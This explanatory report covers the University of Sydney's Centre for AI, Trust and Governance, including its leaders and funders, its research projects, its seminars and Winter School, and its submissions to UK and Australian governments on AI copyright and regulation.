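# The University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance: its seminars, speakers and policy submissions

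## What is the Centre, who runs it and who funds it?

The Centre for AI, Trust and Governance (CAITG) is a research centre at the University of Sydney. Its members study how artificial intelligence affects law, work, education, media and public institutions, and they advise governments on how to regulate it. The University launched the Centre in its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences on 25 February 2025, with Terry Flew, Professor of Digital Communication and Culture, and Kimberlee Weatherall, Professor of Law, as co-directors.

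According to the University of Sydney's launch announcement, *Shaping an ethical AI future* (2025), the Centre exists to do research across disciplines, influence policy so that Australia has "best practice AI regulations", train doctoral students who understand both the technology and its social risks, and work with government, industry and civil society. The training now includes a four-day Winter School for graduate students and early-career researchers, which GDG AI for Science - Australia advertises on its *Centre for AI, Trust & Governance Winter School* page.

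More than 60 researchers take part in the Centre, according to the University of Sydney's *About us* page. This is probably the size of a network rather than a staff. The page names nine people in the leadership and on the committee, and all except the executive officer, Ellissa Nolan, are listed with a post or a research-student place in one of the University's schools or faculties. The committee's members come from business, computer science, architecture, the arts and law.

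The Centre calls its approach "socio-technical". The term generally means studying a technology together with the people who use it and the rules and organisations around it, on the view that its effects come from the combination. Flew made this case at the launch, saying that deepfakes and misinformation are social challenges that "cannot simply be addressed by technological means".

In a small study in the repository of the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, Jacky Zeng, Weatherall and the education researcher Kalervo Gulson examined what happens when students and visitors wear smart glasses on campus. The glasses let a wearer record sound, video and location discreetly. Surveillance law can require everyone's consent to a recording, but generally only where people can reasonably expect privacy. Copyright limits what students may do with a recorded lecture, and wearing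 the glasses in an exam would breach the University's own integrity policy. But the glasses can help people with disabilities, which counts against a simple ban. The researchers suggest explicit policy, education, or both. Nearly all of their analysis depends on where people wear the glasses and under which rules, rather than on how the glasses work.

### The people, and the work they brought with them

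Flew was already running a large research program when the Centre opened, and much of the Centre's work grew out of it. In 2023 he won an Australian Laureate Fellowship, the most prestigious award of the Australian Research Council, the federal body that funds university research. The fellowship is worth A$3,107,127 and runs from 5 February 2024 to 4 February 2029, according to the Council's grant record, *Mediated Trust* (2023).

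The fellowship's subject explains why "trust" is in the Centre's name. The University of Sydney's *Mediated Trust ARC Laureate* page describes trust as always carrying the risk of betrayal, which separates it from faith or certainty. In a complex society, people must trust governments, businesses and media organisations as well as individuals they can judge for themselves. Flew's premise is that the internet has changed how people place trust, because the old media gatekeepers have lost influence and anyone can now publish. He borrows the scholar Balázs Bodó's distinction between trust *in* technology and trust that people experience *through* technology. AI strains both, since people now communicate with machines as well as through them.

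Four lines of research follow from this premise: trust in news, the power of digital platforms (Meta above all), the standing of institutions in Western democracies compared with India and China, and AI. The AI strand compares two meanings of trust. To engineers, a "trusted system" is one that other parts of a computer rely on for their security, while scholars in the humanities and social sciences use trust to mean a relationship between people, or between people and institutions. The public could still be unwilling to rely on a system that meets the engineers' definition. The Australian Research Council's *2023 Laureate Profile* adds corporations and the World Health Organization as case studies, and says the research will produce a single framework for judging how communication builds or erodes trust.

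The fellowship and the Centre are hard to separate. The University of Sydney's *Mediated Trust* page lists Nolan, the Centre's executive officer, among the fellowship's team, and the university's *Our research impact* page counts the Centre's submissions (written responses to government consultations or parliamentary inquiries) among the fellowship's achievements. The Centre also lists the fellowship among its own projects. An article by Flew, Timothy Koskie, Agata Stepnik and Wenjia Tang on Australia's minimum age for social media appears under both names. These overlaps make it hard to count the Centre's own output without some double counting.

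Weatherall has researched and advised on the regulation of technology and intellectual property for more than 20 years, according to her biography at the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, and has written widely on data, privacy and the use of AI in the public sector. She is also a fellow of the Gradient Institute, an independent research institute for ethical AI.

Her other main post is at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). This separate centre spans several universities and studies how automated technologies and society affect each other. It has continued alongside the newer Centre and released its annual report for 2025 in April 2026 (ADM+S, 2026). Campbell (2025) reported in *ADM+S Chief Investigator announced co-director* that Weatherall is one of its chief investigators and co-leads two of its projects. One concerns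 regulation and government use of automated decisions. The other, GenAISim, explores the legal and policy implications of using agents built on language models in policymaking.

Weatherall did much of her best-known policy work in this earlier setting. In 2024 she sat on the Australian Government's temporary AI Expert Group with her ADM+S colleagues Jeannie Paterson and Nicolas Suzor. She led three ADM+S submissions on AI in the same year, and she and an ADM+S team worked with the New South Wales Ombudsman on a report that mapped how state and local governments use automated decision-making. She and the mathematician Geordie Williamson also led the proposal for the inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum, which was held in 2024 and sponsored by a University of Sydney grant scheme. She also belongs to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which the federal Attorney-General's Department convenes.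 All of this work except the reference group predates the Centre, but it helps to explain why the Centre had a voice in Canberra so quickly.

The deputy director, Francesco Bailo, lectures in data analytics in the social sciences. He uses computational methods to study information and politics, and he was first author of the Centre's 2025 submission on Australia's disinformation code.

Rob Nicholls, a senior research associate, holds no directorship but writes more of the Centre's public output than anyone else. In mid-June 2026 the repository listed 19 entries, two of them with the same title and abstract. Nicholls wrote six of the 18 distinct works alone and co-wrote another four. Flew's name is on eight and Weatherall's on three. Nicholls's interests also extend the collection well beyond AI in the narrow sense, to competition law, data centres, critical infrastructure and, in one case,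 Australian television programs for Pacific broadcasters. His biography for the Law Society of NSW's *In-House Corporate Lawyers Forum* (2025) describes a forty-year career that began with a degree in electronics. He has given expert evidence in the Federal Court and advises senior executives of regulators, governments and regulated companies.

Weatherall is by far the most visible member of Sydney Law School at the Centre, but others from the School also take part. Emanuele Scattarreggia, a research student at the School, sits on the committee. The School is a partner in a project on critical minerals, and legal researchers work in several other teams. One of those teams works on synthetic video, and its project covers copyright, personality rights and what still counts as evidence when anyone can generate convincing footage.

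### Themes and current projects

The University of Sydney's *Research* page divides the work into six themes:

- AI and digital creative industries, under Flew: authorship and authenticity in film, journalism, games and the arts.
- AI, platforms and information: the integrity of information, and what algorithms do to languages, cultures and knowledge.
- AI, law and policy: accountability, transparency and regulation in democracies.
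- AI, education and equity, under Gulson: how AI changes teaching and administration, and who loses by it.
- AI, organisations and work, under Daniel Gozman of the business school: the balance between new technology and human labour.
- Civic tech and participation, under Justine Humphry: partnerships with civil society, algorithmic bias and public deliberation about technology policy.

The projects are more varied than these headings suggest. The most ambitious is a plan to develop large AI models for Australia's public sector under public control, which the University of Sydney's *Research projects* page describes as "sovereign" AI. The team, whose researchers come from law, engineering, education and the social sciences, was inspired by Switzerland's open public language model. It wants models that reflect Australia's civic diversity, including Indigenous languages, so that governments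 don't have to depend entirely on proprietary systems. The description includes no computing budget, model size or release date, so it is unclear whether to expect a working model or mainly a design for one.

A second project will build what the University calls the first Southeast Asian AI Barometer. Researchers from five faculties plan to survey citizens of Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam about AI in public infrastructure and services. They will ask about benefits, risks, wellbeing at work, job design and digital transformation, and they intend to design the study with participants. The survey will measure what people believe about AI, which may differ from how AI affects them. The wording of the questions also matters a lot, especially across six countries. George Argyrous, a survey researcher on Flew's team, has written a guide for the Centre on measuring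 institutional trust, in which he first advises defining exactly which institution respondents are being asked about.

The study of informal AI use at work looks at professionals who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, whether or not they have an approved one. Researchers call this "shadow AI". The business school and sociologists at the University of Hohenheim in Germany want to know why people in healthcare, law, finance, education, consulting and journalism do it, and how it becomes normal. They suspect a mix of company policy, unclear regulation and the limits of the official software. The project synthesises theory from information systems, sociology and organisational studies, so it will probably produce governance principles that later fieldwork could test. Those principles are difficult to set because strict rules may lead staff to hide the practice more, while loose ones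 leave nobody clearly responsible for a bad diagnosis or a false citation.

The critical minerals project, which involves the Law School, is more about data than models. Information on a mineral's origin and treatment is spread across miners, processors, manufacturers and recyclers in different countries, and an AI system that relies on incomplete records will give unreliable advice. The team plans a framework for sharing the data and will look at digital product passports, electronic records that follow a product through the supply chain.

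Bailo's project is the most technical of the group. He and colleagues from media studies and engineering are developing a platform that uses generative AI to simulate many people at once, each with a personality, a setting and social rules to follow. They hope to observe how misinformation spreads through this simulated population and to test policies on it before anyone applies them to real people. The simulation is useful only if the population reacts as a human one would, which needs checking against human data each time. The project resembles Weatherall's GenAISim, which belongs to a different centre, ADM+S.

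The list also includes a pain-assessment tool for patients who cannot speak, a space where the public can practise dealing with robots, and interviews with first-year students about how they used AI to prepare for their final school exams. Most of these descriptions are of planned work, so they show what the Centre chooses to study, but it is too early to judge the results.

### The funders and the question of independence

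The Centre thanks five funding partners by name: the Yim Family Foundation, the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, IBM, Google, and Tattarang, the Forrest family's private investment group. It doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell from the list whether any one partner provides much of the budget. The only large sum on the public record is Flew's taxpayer-funded fellowship, which goes to his research program.

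Google's support is the best documented of the five. On 31 March 2026 the University of Sydney (2026) announced that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, would fund six of the University's research projects, including the Centre, under Google Australia's billion-dollar Digital Future Initiative. The other projects include work on quantum computing, the efficiency of language models and how conversational AI adapts to its users. The University did not say in the announcement how much any of the six would receive. Speaking for the Centre, Nicholls said the money would let it "pursue bold, innovative research".

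Google and IBM both sell AI systems, and Google also runs some of the platforms whose regulation the Centre writes about. Funding can matter even if a company never asks researchers to change anything. Researchers may drift towards questions that a sponsor is happy to fund, or hesitate over a harsh conclusion when a grant is due for renewal. Even if neither happens, a minister or a rival company can use the funding as a reason to discount the Centre's advice. None of the published material shows that a funder has altered the Centre's work, and a grant alone is not evidence that one has.

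The Centre says it is committed to research independence and protects it through transparency, "strict conflict-of-interest protocols" and a governance framework that shields researchers from outside influence. These are the right things to promise, but the statement is a single paragraph and doesn't specify who decides that a conflict exists or what happens next. The same rules would presumably have to cover private consulting as well as grants, because Nicholls advises both regulated companies and the bodies that regulate them.

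When the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University released a report on how to regulate technology, the university's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022) stated that Microsoft had sponsored it, so readers could take the sponsor into account. The Sydney Centre's list of partners covers the institution as a whole and does not match donors to projects, which makes it harder for readers to do the same with its work.

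However, one report suggests that the Centre was not anxious to please a prospective donor. The Centre published it on 4 February 2026, eight weeks before the University announced Google's grant. In it, Nicholls (2026) argued that digital platforms should need a licence to operate in Australia, and cited litigation against Google among his examples of how slowly the present system works. The library record for the report lists no sponsor. But Nicholls wrote it before the grant became public, so it is weaker evidence of how freely the Centre will write now that Google is one of its funders.

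## What happens at its seminars and events, and who speaks?

The Centre holds separate talks, some by visiting scholars, and in July 2026 it added a four-day Winter School. Its public pages show no numbered seminar series or fixed calendar. Bookings for the talks go through the ticketing site Eventbrite, which shows a running count of each organiser's events. The count was eight on the listing for a February 2026 seminar and nine on the listing for another talk. The count doesn't include titles, so it is unclear what most of the nine events were. Some may be larger events that the Centre supports and other bodies help to run. The table lists five events that the Centre ran or supported.

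| Date | Event | Main speakers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | Launch of the Edelman Trust Barometer's Australian report | Terry Flew; Tom Robinson, Edelman Australia | Talks and a panel, about 160 people |
| 17 February 2026 | Seminar on conspiracy beliefs in Ireland | Jane Suiter, Dublin City University | One hour, in person |
| No date on the listing | Talk on AI and meaningful work | Caroline Ruiner, University of Hohenheim | One hour, in person |
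| 4 June 2026 | "Practicing Trust", Cape Town | Admire Mare, University of Johannesburg; Herman Wasserman, Stellenbosch University | One-day conference event |
| 27–30 July 2026 | AI Winter School | Flew, Kimberlee Weatherall, Noshir Contractor and others | Four days, in person, 25 places |

The Edelman event came three weeks after the Centre's own launch. Edelman is a public relations firm that publishes a regular survey of trust in institutions. Its *Be the First to Access the 2025 Trust Barometer Australia Report* (2025) advertised the launch of the report as a partnership with the University and the Centre. Flew gave the opening keynote, and Robinson, the firm's Australian chief executive, presented the results. The main finding, according to the University of Sydney's *Launch of the 25th Edelman Trust Barometer* (2025), was that Australia had slipped into "distrust territory" amid a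 widespread sense of grievance. Edelman advises organisations on their reputations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the event was probably closer to an industry briefing than to a research seminar.

### Jane Suiter on conspiracy beliefs in Ireland

Suiter's talk was an ordinary research seminar. She is a professor of communications who works on disinformation and public deliberation, and has held research and oversight roles in the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which brings members of the public together to debate policy. She came to Sydney as a visiting scholar and spoke from 1 pm to 2 pm in the University's Quadrangle building.

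Suiter asked how, and for whom, conspiracy beliefs spread from one subject to another in a country with high trust in its institutions. Ireland is a good place to study this because conspiracy beliefs and high institutional trust coexist there. According to the abstract in the University of Sydney's *Political Efficacy, Ideology and Cross-Domain Conspiracy Beliefs in Ireland*, roughly half the population is unsure whether a given conspiracy theory is true. Suiter and her colleagues used three statistical models to analyse data from the 2024 Irish Election Study, which has a representative sample.

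The first was ordinary least squares regression. It treats a person's belief score as a weighted sum of their characteristics,

belief = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error,

where each x is something like age, education or trust in the courts, and it picks the weights b that make the squared errors as small as possible. The weights are easy to read, but the model misses any effect that isn't a straight line unless the researcher builds it in. The other two models were random forests. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and combines their predictions, so it can pick up thresholds and combinations of traits that a simple regression would miss. Suiter's team used one version to predict a score (a regressor) and another to predict which category a person falls into (a classifier).

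Belief in one conspiracy theory was the strongest predictor of belief in others, even when the theories were unrelated. This fits well with what researchers call the "monological" view, that conspiracy thinking is more a general outlook than a set of separate conclusions about separate events. A known weakness of such surveys is that some respondents tend to agree with any statement they see, which makes them appear to believe every theory.

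Once the researchers included political efficacy, a person's sense that they have a voice in politics and that it counts, demographic characteristics lost most of their power to explain either conspiracy belief or trust in institutions. Efficacy was the strongest predictor of general conspiracy belief. But trust in institutions had the highest "permutation importance" of all the predictors. This measures how much worse a model's predictions get when someone shuffles one variable's values at random among the respondents. Trust also seemed to override efficacy when both were in the model.

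These two seemingly contradictory results could both hold if people who feel unheard come to distrust institutions, and that distrust then opens them to conspiracy theories. Adding trust to the model would then remove much of efficacy's apparent effect. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who believes that a secret group runs the country has good reason to think their vote is worthless. Associations in survey data can't show which direction is right. The ranking is also less certain than it sounds, because shuffling one of two closely related variables leaves much of the same information in the other.

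Lower conspiracy belief was also associated with greater trust in journalism but not with greater use of it, which suggests that seeing more news may not be enough to reduce such belief. Attitudes to immigration and ethnic minorities were the most important predictors of whether people accepted or dismissed "globalist" conspiracy theories. These attitudes also helped to predict acceptance of every other type of theory in the study, but not rejection. The abstract has no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large any of these differences are.

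None of this concerns AI directly. It belongs to the "trust" half of the Centre's name, and to Flew's research program in particular.

### Work, journalism and "AI safety"

Ruiner's talk was closer to the Centre's work on AI. She is a sociologist at Hohenheim, the German university whose researchers are studying unapproved AI use with Sydney's business school. She asked whether AI makes professional work feel less meaningful. She and her colleagues combined an experiment on AI-supported writing with interviews of physicians and lawyers. They found that AI "does not directly diminish meaningful work", according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Caroline Ruiner*, and that mental effort was the key mechanism. People find work meaningful when it makes them think and they feel in control of it. AI could still make work less meaningful indirectly, by removing that effort, and many employers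 buy AI tools to save effort.

The Cape Town event was a one-day preconference of the International Communication Association, a scholarly body that Flew once led. The Centre was one of four partners and sponsors, and four of the seven organisers came from the University of Sydney. Mare opened the day by drawing on African sociology and anthropology to argue that trust grows out of relationships, history and everyday media use. This argument challenges frameworks from the global North. Wasserman spoke about cynicism towards the media in South Africa and how journalists and communities might rebuild trust through dialogue. Flew presented his theory of mediated trust.

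Most of the other papers in the University of Sydney's *Practicing Trust* (2026) are about journalism. Lydia Cheng of Nanyang Technological University reported early results from interviews with 12 Malaysian lifestyle journalists. Most thought AI was more acceptable in hard news than in their own work, which they regard as creative. In an earlier survey, Australian news consumers said the opposite. Cheng plans to interview Australian and Filipino journalists too, which should show whether the difference is between journalists and news consumers or between countries.

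Leeam Azoulay of Rutgers University presented the only paper directly about AI safety. Social media companies call their work on protecting users "trust and safety", while AI companies increasingly say "AI safety", and Azoulay asks what happened to trust. Her project compares 180 job descriptions, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side and Meta, TikTok and YouTube on the other. She wants to know whether the companies treat trust as a technical matter of reliable outputs or as something they must earn from users. Flew draws the same distinction between engineers' and social scientists' meanings of trust. Job advertisements are a reasonable guide to how a company describes its work to recruits, but a weaker guide to what its staff do. Google also owns YouTube, so the two sides overlap.

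### The AI Winter School

The Winter School was the Centre's largest teaching event and the first of its kind there. Graduate students, postdoctoral scholars and early-career researchers from any discipline could compete for 25 places. The fee was A$400 before tax, and participants paid for their own travel and accommodation, according to the Centre's *Centre for AI, Trust & Governance Winter School 2026* (2026). Applications were due by 30 May 2026. Participants who finished were to get a statement of completion but no formal micro-credential.

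The Centre issued its *AI Winter School* (2026) programme in June and warned that sessions might change, so details may have differed on the day. The plan for Monday was an introduction to AI in research. Flew was to speak on how AI is reshaping the social sciences, George Argyrous on using it to support research, and Weatherall on research ethics, for up to an hour. Francesco Bailo was then to use recent survey data to show how researchers use AI. In the afternoon, Kazjon Grace, who has studied AI and creativity for two decades, was to discuss the problem of asking a language model a question that has no single right answer.

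Tuesday was the technical day, and Nathaniel Butterworth, a program manager at Google with a doctorate in geophysics, was scheduled to teach every session. He began with Python, the programming language used in most AI work. The second session compared two ways of adapting a language model to a researcher's own data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on that data, while retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model unchanged and fetches relevant passages for it to use when it answers. In the afternoon, participants would use Google's Agent Development Kit and other methods to build "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The last session was on Antigravity, Google's AI-assisted code editor.

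Google also funds the Centre. Two of the day's four sessions used Google's tools by name, and no other AI company had a comparable place in the program. The timetable did identify Butterworth as a Google employee, and much of what he was to teach would apply to other companies' products. But beginners often stay with whatever they learn first, and a Centre that studies the power of technology companies could easily have had the class compare Google's tools with a rival or open-source one.

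Wednesday's sessions were about reading and writing. Angus Fisk, a data science trainer at the University, had a session on prompting that also covered bias, invented answers, privacy and control over data. Bailo was to show how agents can search, screen and summarise sources for a literature review, and where they fail, for instance on citation accuracy. Bronwen Dyson asked participants to bring unpublished writing and refine it with AI without losing their own voice. Louisa Shen closed the day with a discussion of whether AI can be original, and whether denying that it is an author also lets companies deny responsibility.

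On Thursday the class was to use language models to label text, such as open-ended survey answers. Participants would first give the model only instructions, then add a few worked examples, and compare the results to see where it struggled. Justin Miller of Zhejiang University followed with agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many interacting individuals and observe what emerges. Participants would build or try out a simple model in which language models control the individuals, similar to Bailo's misinformation simulator.

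Contractor, a professor of behavioural sciences at Northwestern University who studies how networks form and perform, gave a keynote that afternoon on the wider use of AI in research. He argues that researchers should use AI to change the questions they ask, moving from networks of people to simulated societies of people and machines. He thinks they are tempted instead to use it as a faster substitute for what they already do or as a way to do more of it. In his abstract, he also promised to consider what this change puts at risk. One obvious risk, which Bailo's simulator also faces, is that the simulated people may not behave like real ones.

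By a rough count, 12 of the 16 sessions taught research methods or tools, and two more gave participants time to discuss their own projects. The other two, the opening session and Shen's, went furthest into ethics and wider social questions. None had regulation as its main subject, and the description of Shen's session explicitly excluded copyright law. This emphasis is sensible for 25 researchers from any discipline, who will mostly need to use AI rather than regulate it. But the Centre said at its launch that it wanted doctoral students to understand both the technology and its social risks, and the Winter School gave far more time to the technology.

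### Forerunners and neighbouring events

An event that predates the Centre focused more on law and policy. On 27 September 2023 the University's Discipline of Media and Communications held a one-day symposium on AI, governance and trust, in person and online. Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, gave the opening keynote on training data. Developers scrape billions of texts and images from the internet and treat them as "ground truth", and Crawford asked what happens when this strips the material of its context and origin. Her example, according to the University of Sydney's *AI, Governance and Trust in Digital Societies* (2023), was LAION-5B, a set of almost six billion pairs of images and captions. Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, then spoke about the dangers of using AI in government decisions without safeguards.

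Lyria Bennett Moses and Weatherall then spoke on an hour-long panel about legal and ethical challenges, and Johanna Weaver and Joanne Gray spoke for half an hour on policy and governance, according to the University of Sydney's timetable. Flew, Kalervo Gulson and Justine Humphry, who were also on the program, now lead research themes at the Centre, so the symposium looks much like an early version of it. Flew returned to the subject on 10 April 2024 with a lunchtime talk, the University of Sydney's *Time for Trust* (2024), on how scale and technology shape trust.

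The first Australian AI Safety Forum opened on 7 November 2024, more than three months before the Centre did. Almost 100 researchers, policymakers and industry professionals met for two days at the Sydney Knowledge Hub, on the University's campus. EIN Presswire's *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (2024) lists as supporters several parts of the University, including the faculty that now houses the Centre, along with the Gradient Institute, the AI safety group Timaeus and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It does not list ADM+S. Weatherall, who had led the proposal with Geordie Williamson, was the press contact and apologised to applicants who missed out because the venue was full.

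The Forum took its agenda from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which discusses large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI. The Centre's own events rarely cover these dangers, apart from job losses. The Centre mostly invites people who study how AI affects trust, media, work and research.

Two weeks after the Forum, on 21 November 2024, the Brazilian technology lawyer Leonardo Parentoni spoke about the pros and cons of different ways to regulate disruptive technologies. He also presented his own three-level scheme for classifying how far AI interferes in human decisions. The University of Sydney Law School's *Regulating disruptive technologies* (2024) lists the hosts as the Law School, ADM+S and a research group at the University of Technology Sydney. The talk was free, and lawyers could count it towards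 their professional training.

Some later events featured the same people but were not the Centre's. The nearest thing to a regular series is a set of reading seminars that Flew convened from August to November 2025, as part of his fellowship, for doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. The University of Sydney's *Trust, Institutions and Governance* (2025) lists the weekly readings on theories of trust. Flew and Bailo were also among nine speakers at a symposium on images and trust, which was part of a School research series. The Power Institute's *Believing what you see* (2025) dates the symposium to 10 October 2025.

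Bailo's talk there dealt with regulation more directly than anything in the Winter School. He used the example of an online community for the image generator Stable Diffusion to argue that rigid "risk-based" rules, which set duties according to how dangerous a use of AI appears, work poorly when people keep repurposing images. According to the University of Sydney's *Believing What You See* (2025), Flew treated worries about misinformation largely as a consumer protection issue.

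### How to attend, and what there is to watch or hear

The newsletter is the most reliable way to hear about new events. People can sign up for it on the Centre's University of Sydney home page, which also has a link for becoming a member. They register for individual talks through Eventbrite. Suiter and Ruiner both spoke in person, and neither listing offers a stream or a recording, so people outside Sydney probably missed them. The Winter School was also in person only. Its organisers described it as a foundation for future growth, which suggests they hope to run it again.

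Flew's fellowship offers more to people who can't attend. Its blog, on the University of Sydney's Mediated Trust site, has video interviews with team members and an account of a talk by Rohan Alexander on making data science trustworthy and reproducible. Flew also discusses how to rebuild trust in institutions on *Time for Trust*, a podcast with the same title as his 2024 talk. The podcast had reached its 30th episode, a conversation about whether a university degree is still worth the price. The blog and podcast are separate productions, not recordings of the Centre's seminars.

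## What has it told governments about AI?

Since 2024 Australian policymakers have been debating whether AI needs its own law or existing laws can deal with it, and much of the Centre's advice concerns that question. In August 2024 the federal industry department published ten voluntary "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI, covering areas such as testing, risk planning and openness about data. A month later the government proposed a mandatory version for high-risk uses. One response was *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic policy.

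The Productivity Commission soon had its own inquiry. In an interim report released on 5 August 2025, it proposed holding back the mandatory guardrails until agencies had checked existing laws for gaps, and it took comments until 15 September. The government then changed course and relied on existing laws in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Eight days later, the Commission welcomed the move away from the guardrails in the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

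In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) took the same position in its response to a Senate inquiry on adopting AI. The response doesn't mention the guardrails. It describes a new AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but it will not be a regulator. The response also lists changes to particular laws. From 10 December 2026, for example, organisations under the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. The Prime Minister announced AI standards in July 2026, and Parliament also has a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

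### Copyright: advice to the United Kingdom

The Centre made its first submission on AI to the UK government. Developers copy huge numbers of books, images and web pages to train their models, and copying normally requires the copyright owner's permission. In December 2024 the UK government (2024) proposed an exception with rights reservation, which would let developers train on copyright works unless the rights holder had opted out. The Centre's response to the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* is dated 20 February 2025, five days before the consultation closed and the Centre launched. It was one of 11,520 responses, according to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*.

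In *Submission to the UK Copyright and AI Consultation*, Weatherall and Flew (2025) praised the UK consultation paper for recognising that AI training is global and that creators' rights can conflict with technological progress. Their main complaint was that creators and rights holders often want different things. A novelist or an academic may have signed the copyright over to a publisher, which can then sell access to an AI developer. They therefore wanted creators' representatives to take part in licensing negotiations. They also supported rights retention for academic authors, which generally lets researchers keep some control over their articles after publication.

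An example shows why this matters and why rights reservation is hard to operate. Suppose a historian writes a journal article about a flood and includes a photographer's picture of it. She assigns the copyright in her text to the publisher, while the photographer keeps the copyright in the picture. The article appears on the publisher's website, and the historian puts a copy in her university's online library.

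The publisher puts a machine-readable notice on its own site reserving its rights. A developer's software then finds the library copy, which has no notice. The publisher owns the text on both sites but controls only its own, so the developer can't easily tell whether the reservation applies to the library copy. The photographer also wants to opt out, but she controls neither site. With two owners there are four combinations of choices, and the developer is free to copy the whole article only if neither opts out. Each additional owner doubles the number of combinations, but there is still only one that lets the developer copy everything.

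The historian has no say. If the publisher licenses its whole archive, she may get nothing, and if the publisher refuses, she can't choose to let AI systems learn from her research. The Productivity Commission lists an existing licensing deal that lets Microsoft train on academic journals from the publisher Informa.

Weatherall and Flew pointed out that online intermediaries complicate this further. The terms of the discussion site Reddit let it license users' posts for AI training, while YouTube lets each user decide whether outside developers can train AI on their content. A person who posts the same text on several sites may therefore have agreed to AI training on some but not others.

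Europe's experience since then supports their doubts. The European Union is the only jurisdiction with an opt-out in its exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. Its directive sets no standard way to opt out, so rights holders try many methods and developers struggle to tell which are legally effective. The Productivity Commission concluded that the system had not been successful so far. It quoted a report for the European Parliament which found that the exception "neither reliably permits nor clearly prohibits AI training".

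Weatherall and Flew suggested considering collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many owners. In the example, the developer could deal with one organisation if the publisher and the photographer both belonged to it. An extended version would also cover owners who never joined, unless they opted out. But that brings back the problem of recording opt-outs. The Commission added that the organisation might have to keep records on hundreds of millions of websites and divide small payments among their owners. Developers could also avoid the fees by training in a country that lets them copy for free. Collective licensing therefore looks more promising for books and journals than for the open web.

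The submission's third subject was transparency. Rights holders want developers to disclose their training material, because otherwise they can't tell whether their work has been used. Developers object that their choice of data helps distinguish their models from those of other companies. Weatherall and Flew supported disclosure by developers but wanted rights holders to be open in return. Asking this of rights holders is reasonable, because a developer willing to pay must first find out whom to pay. Copyright arises automatically in Australia, without a register of owners, and much online material doesn't identify its owner.

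They also warned that transparency could expose developers to copyright lawsuits in other countries. A list published to satisfy British law could presumably be used as evidence in an American court, and developers already faced more than 40 cases in the United States by May 2025. The warning is useful to developers, so the submission did not argue only for the creative industries.

### What Australia decided on AI training

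The same question came up in Australia six months later, when the Commission asked in its interim report whether the country should have its own exception for text and data mining. Weatherall described the problems for both creators and developers in a radio interview reported in the ADM+S Centre's *Expert calls for baseline AI regulation to protect creators* (2025). Developers had used people's work without permission, mostly overseas, some of it from collections such as Books3, which includes pirated books. An Australian creator who sued at home might struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign defendant. Developers who wanted to train AI responsibly in Australia would also have difficulty, because the exceptions are narrow and there is no central system for obtaining licences.

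The Australian Government ruled out the exception in 2025 and confirmed this in its March 2026 response. It has also consulted the Copyright and AI Reference Group, to which Weatherall belongs, on licensing arrangements, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. In March it was still considering the group's feedback.

The Commission concluded more tentatively that an exception was premature. It recommended monitoring licensing markets, creators' royalty income and overseas court decisions for three years, then holding an independent review if the uncertainty remained. Its best argument for waiting is that an exception would be hard to undo, because models trained under it would keep what they had learned even if Parliament later repealed it. Licensing markets are also developing for books, music and news, and free copying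 could stop them from growing.

The decision leaves both of the problems that Weatherall raised unresolved. It gives Australian creators limited protection, because Australian copyright law doesn't apply to training overseas, and the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's measured AI computing capacity in May 2025. A small claims forum could make it cheaper for creators to pursue a local infringer, but it would do little to help them against a defendant in California. Local developers still have no practical way to license most of the open web. Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, supplies, by its own estimate, 70–90% of the training data for many language models.

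### The reply to the Productivity Commission

*Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Weatherall, Flew and colleagues, 2025) responded to two of the Commission's interim reports, one on data and technology and the other on the workforce. Weatherall and Flew wrote it with Francesco Bailo, Kalervo Gulson, José-Miguel Bello-Villarino and Daniel Gozman, and the six came from the University's arts faculty, law school and business school. The University library dates the document 21 October 2025, more than a month after comments closed, but this is probably when staff added it to the collection.

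Its central argument is that data, AI and skills are part of wider social, cultural and institutional changes, as well as being technical and economic matters, so policy has to fit the setting. This applies the Centre's socio-technical approach to productivity. The summary makes no specific recommendations, and the argument alone does little to decide what policy should be, since the Commission also wanted regulators to look at each use of AI separately.

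Sheard, Suzor and colleagues wrote a much more pointed submission to the same inquiry, *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*. They accused the Commission of misunderstanding the law, overlooking research on who bears the risks of AI, making errors about developments overseas and disregarding recent findings by regulators and law reform bodies. Weatherall was one of the five authors, but this was almost certainly the ADM+S submission rather than the Centre's.

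### Baseline rules or a light touch?

The Commission's case for a light touch starts from the claim that few of AI's harms are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and fake images existed before AI, which can make them cheaper and more common. A law against the harm itself covers every tool, including those not yet invented, while a law about AI may miss the same harm caused in another way. Australia took the first approach in 2024, when it made sharing sexual images without consent a crime whether the images are real or fake.

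The Productivity Commission therefore wants each agency to ask how people use AI in its field, how much extra risk this creates, and whether existing law covers that risk. If it doesn't, the agency should first try better guidance, stronger enforcement or an amendment. A new law should apply to all technologies where possible, and a law specific to AI should be the last resort. The Commission doesn't rule one out, and compares AI with cars, which have their own design rules in Australia because general laws would not make them safe enough.

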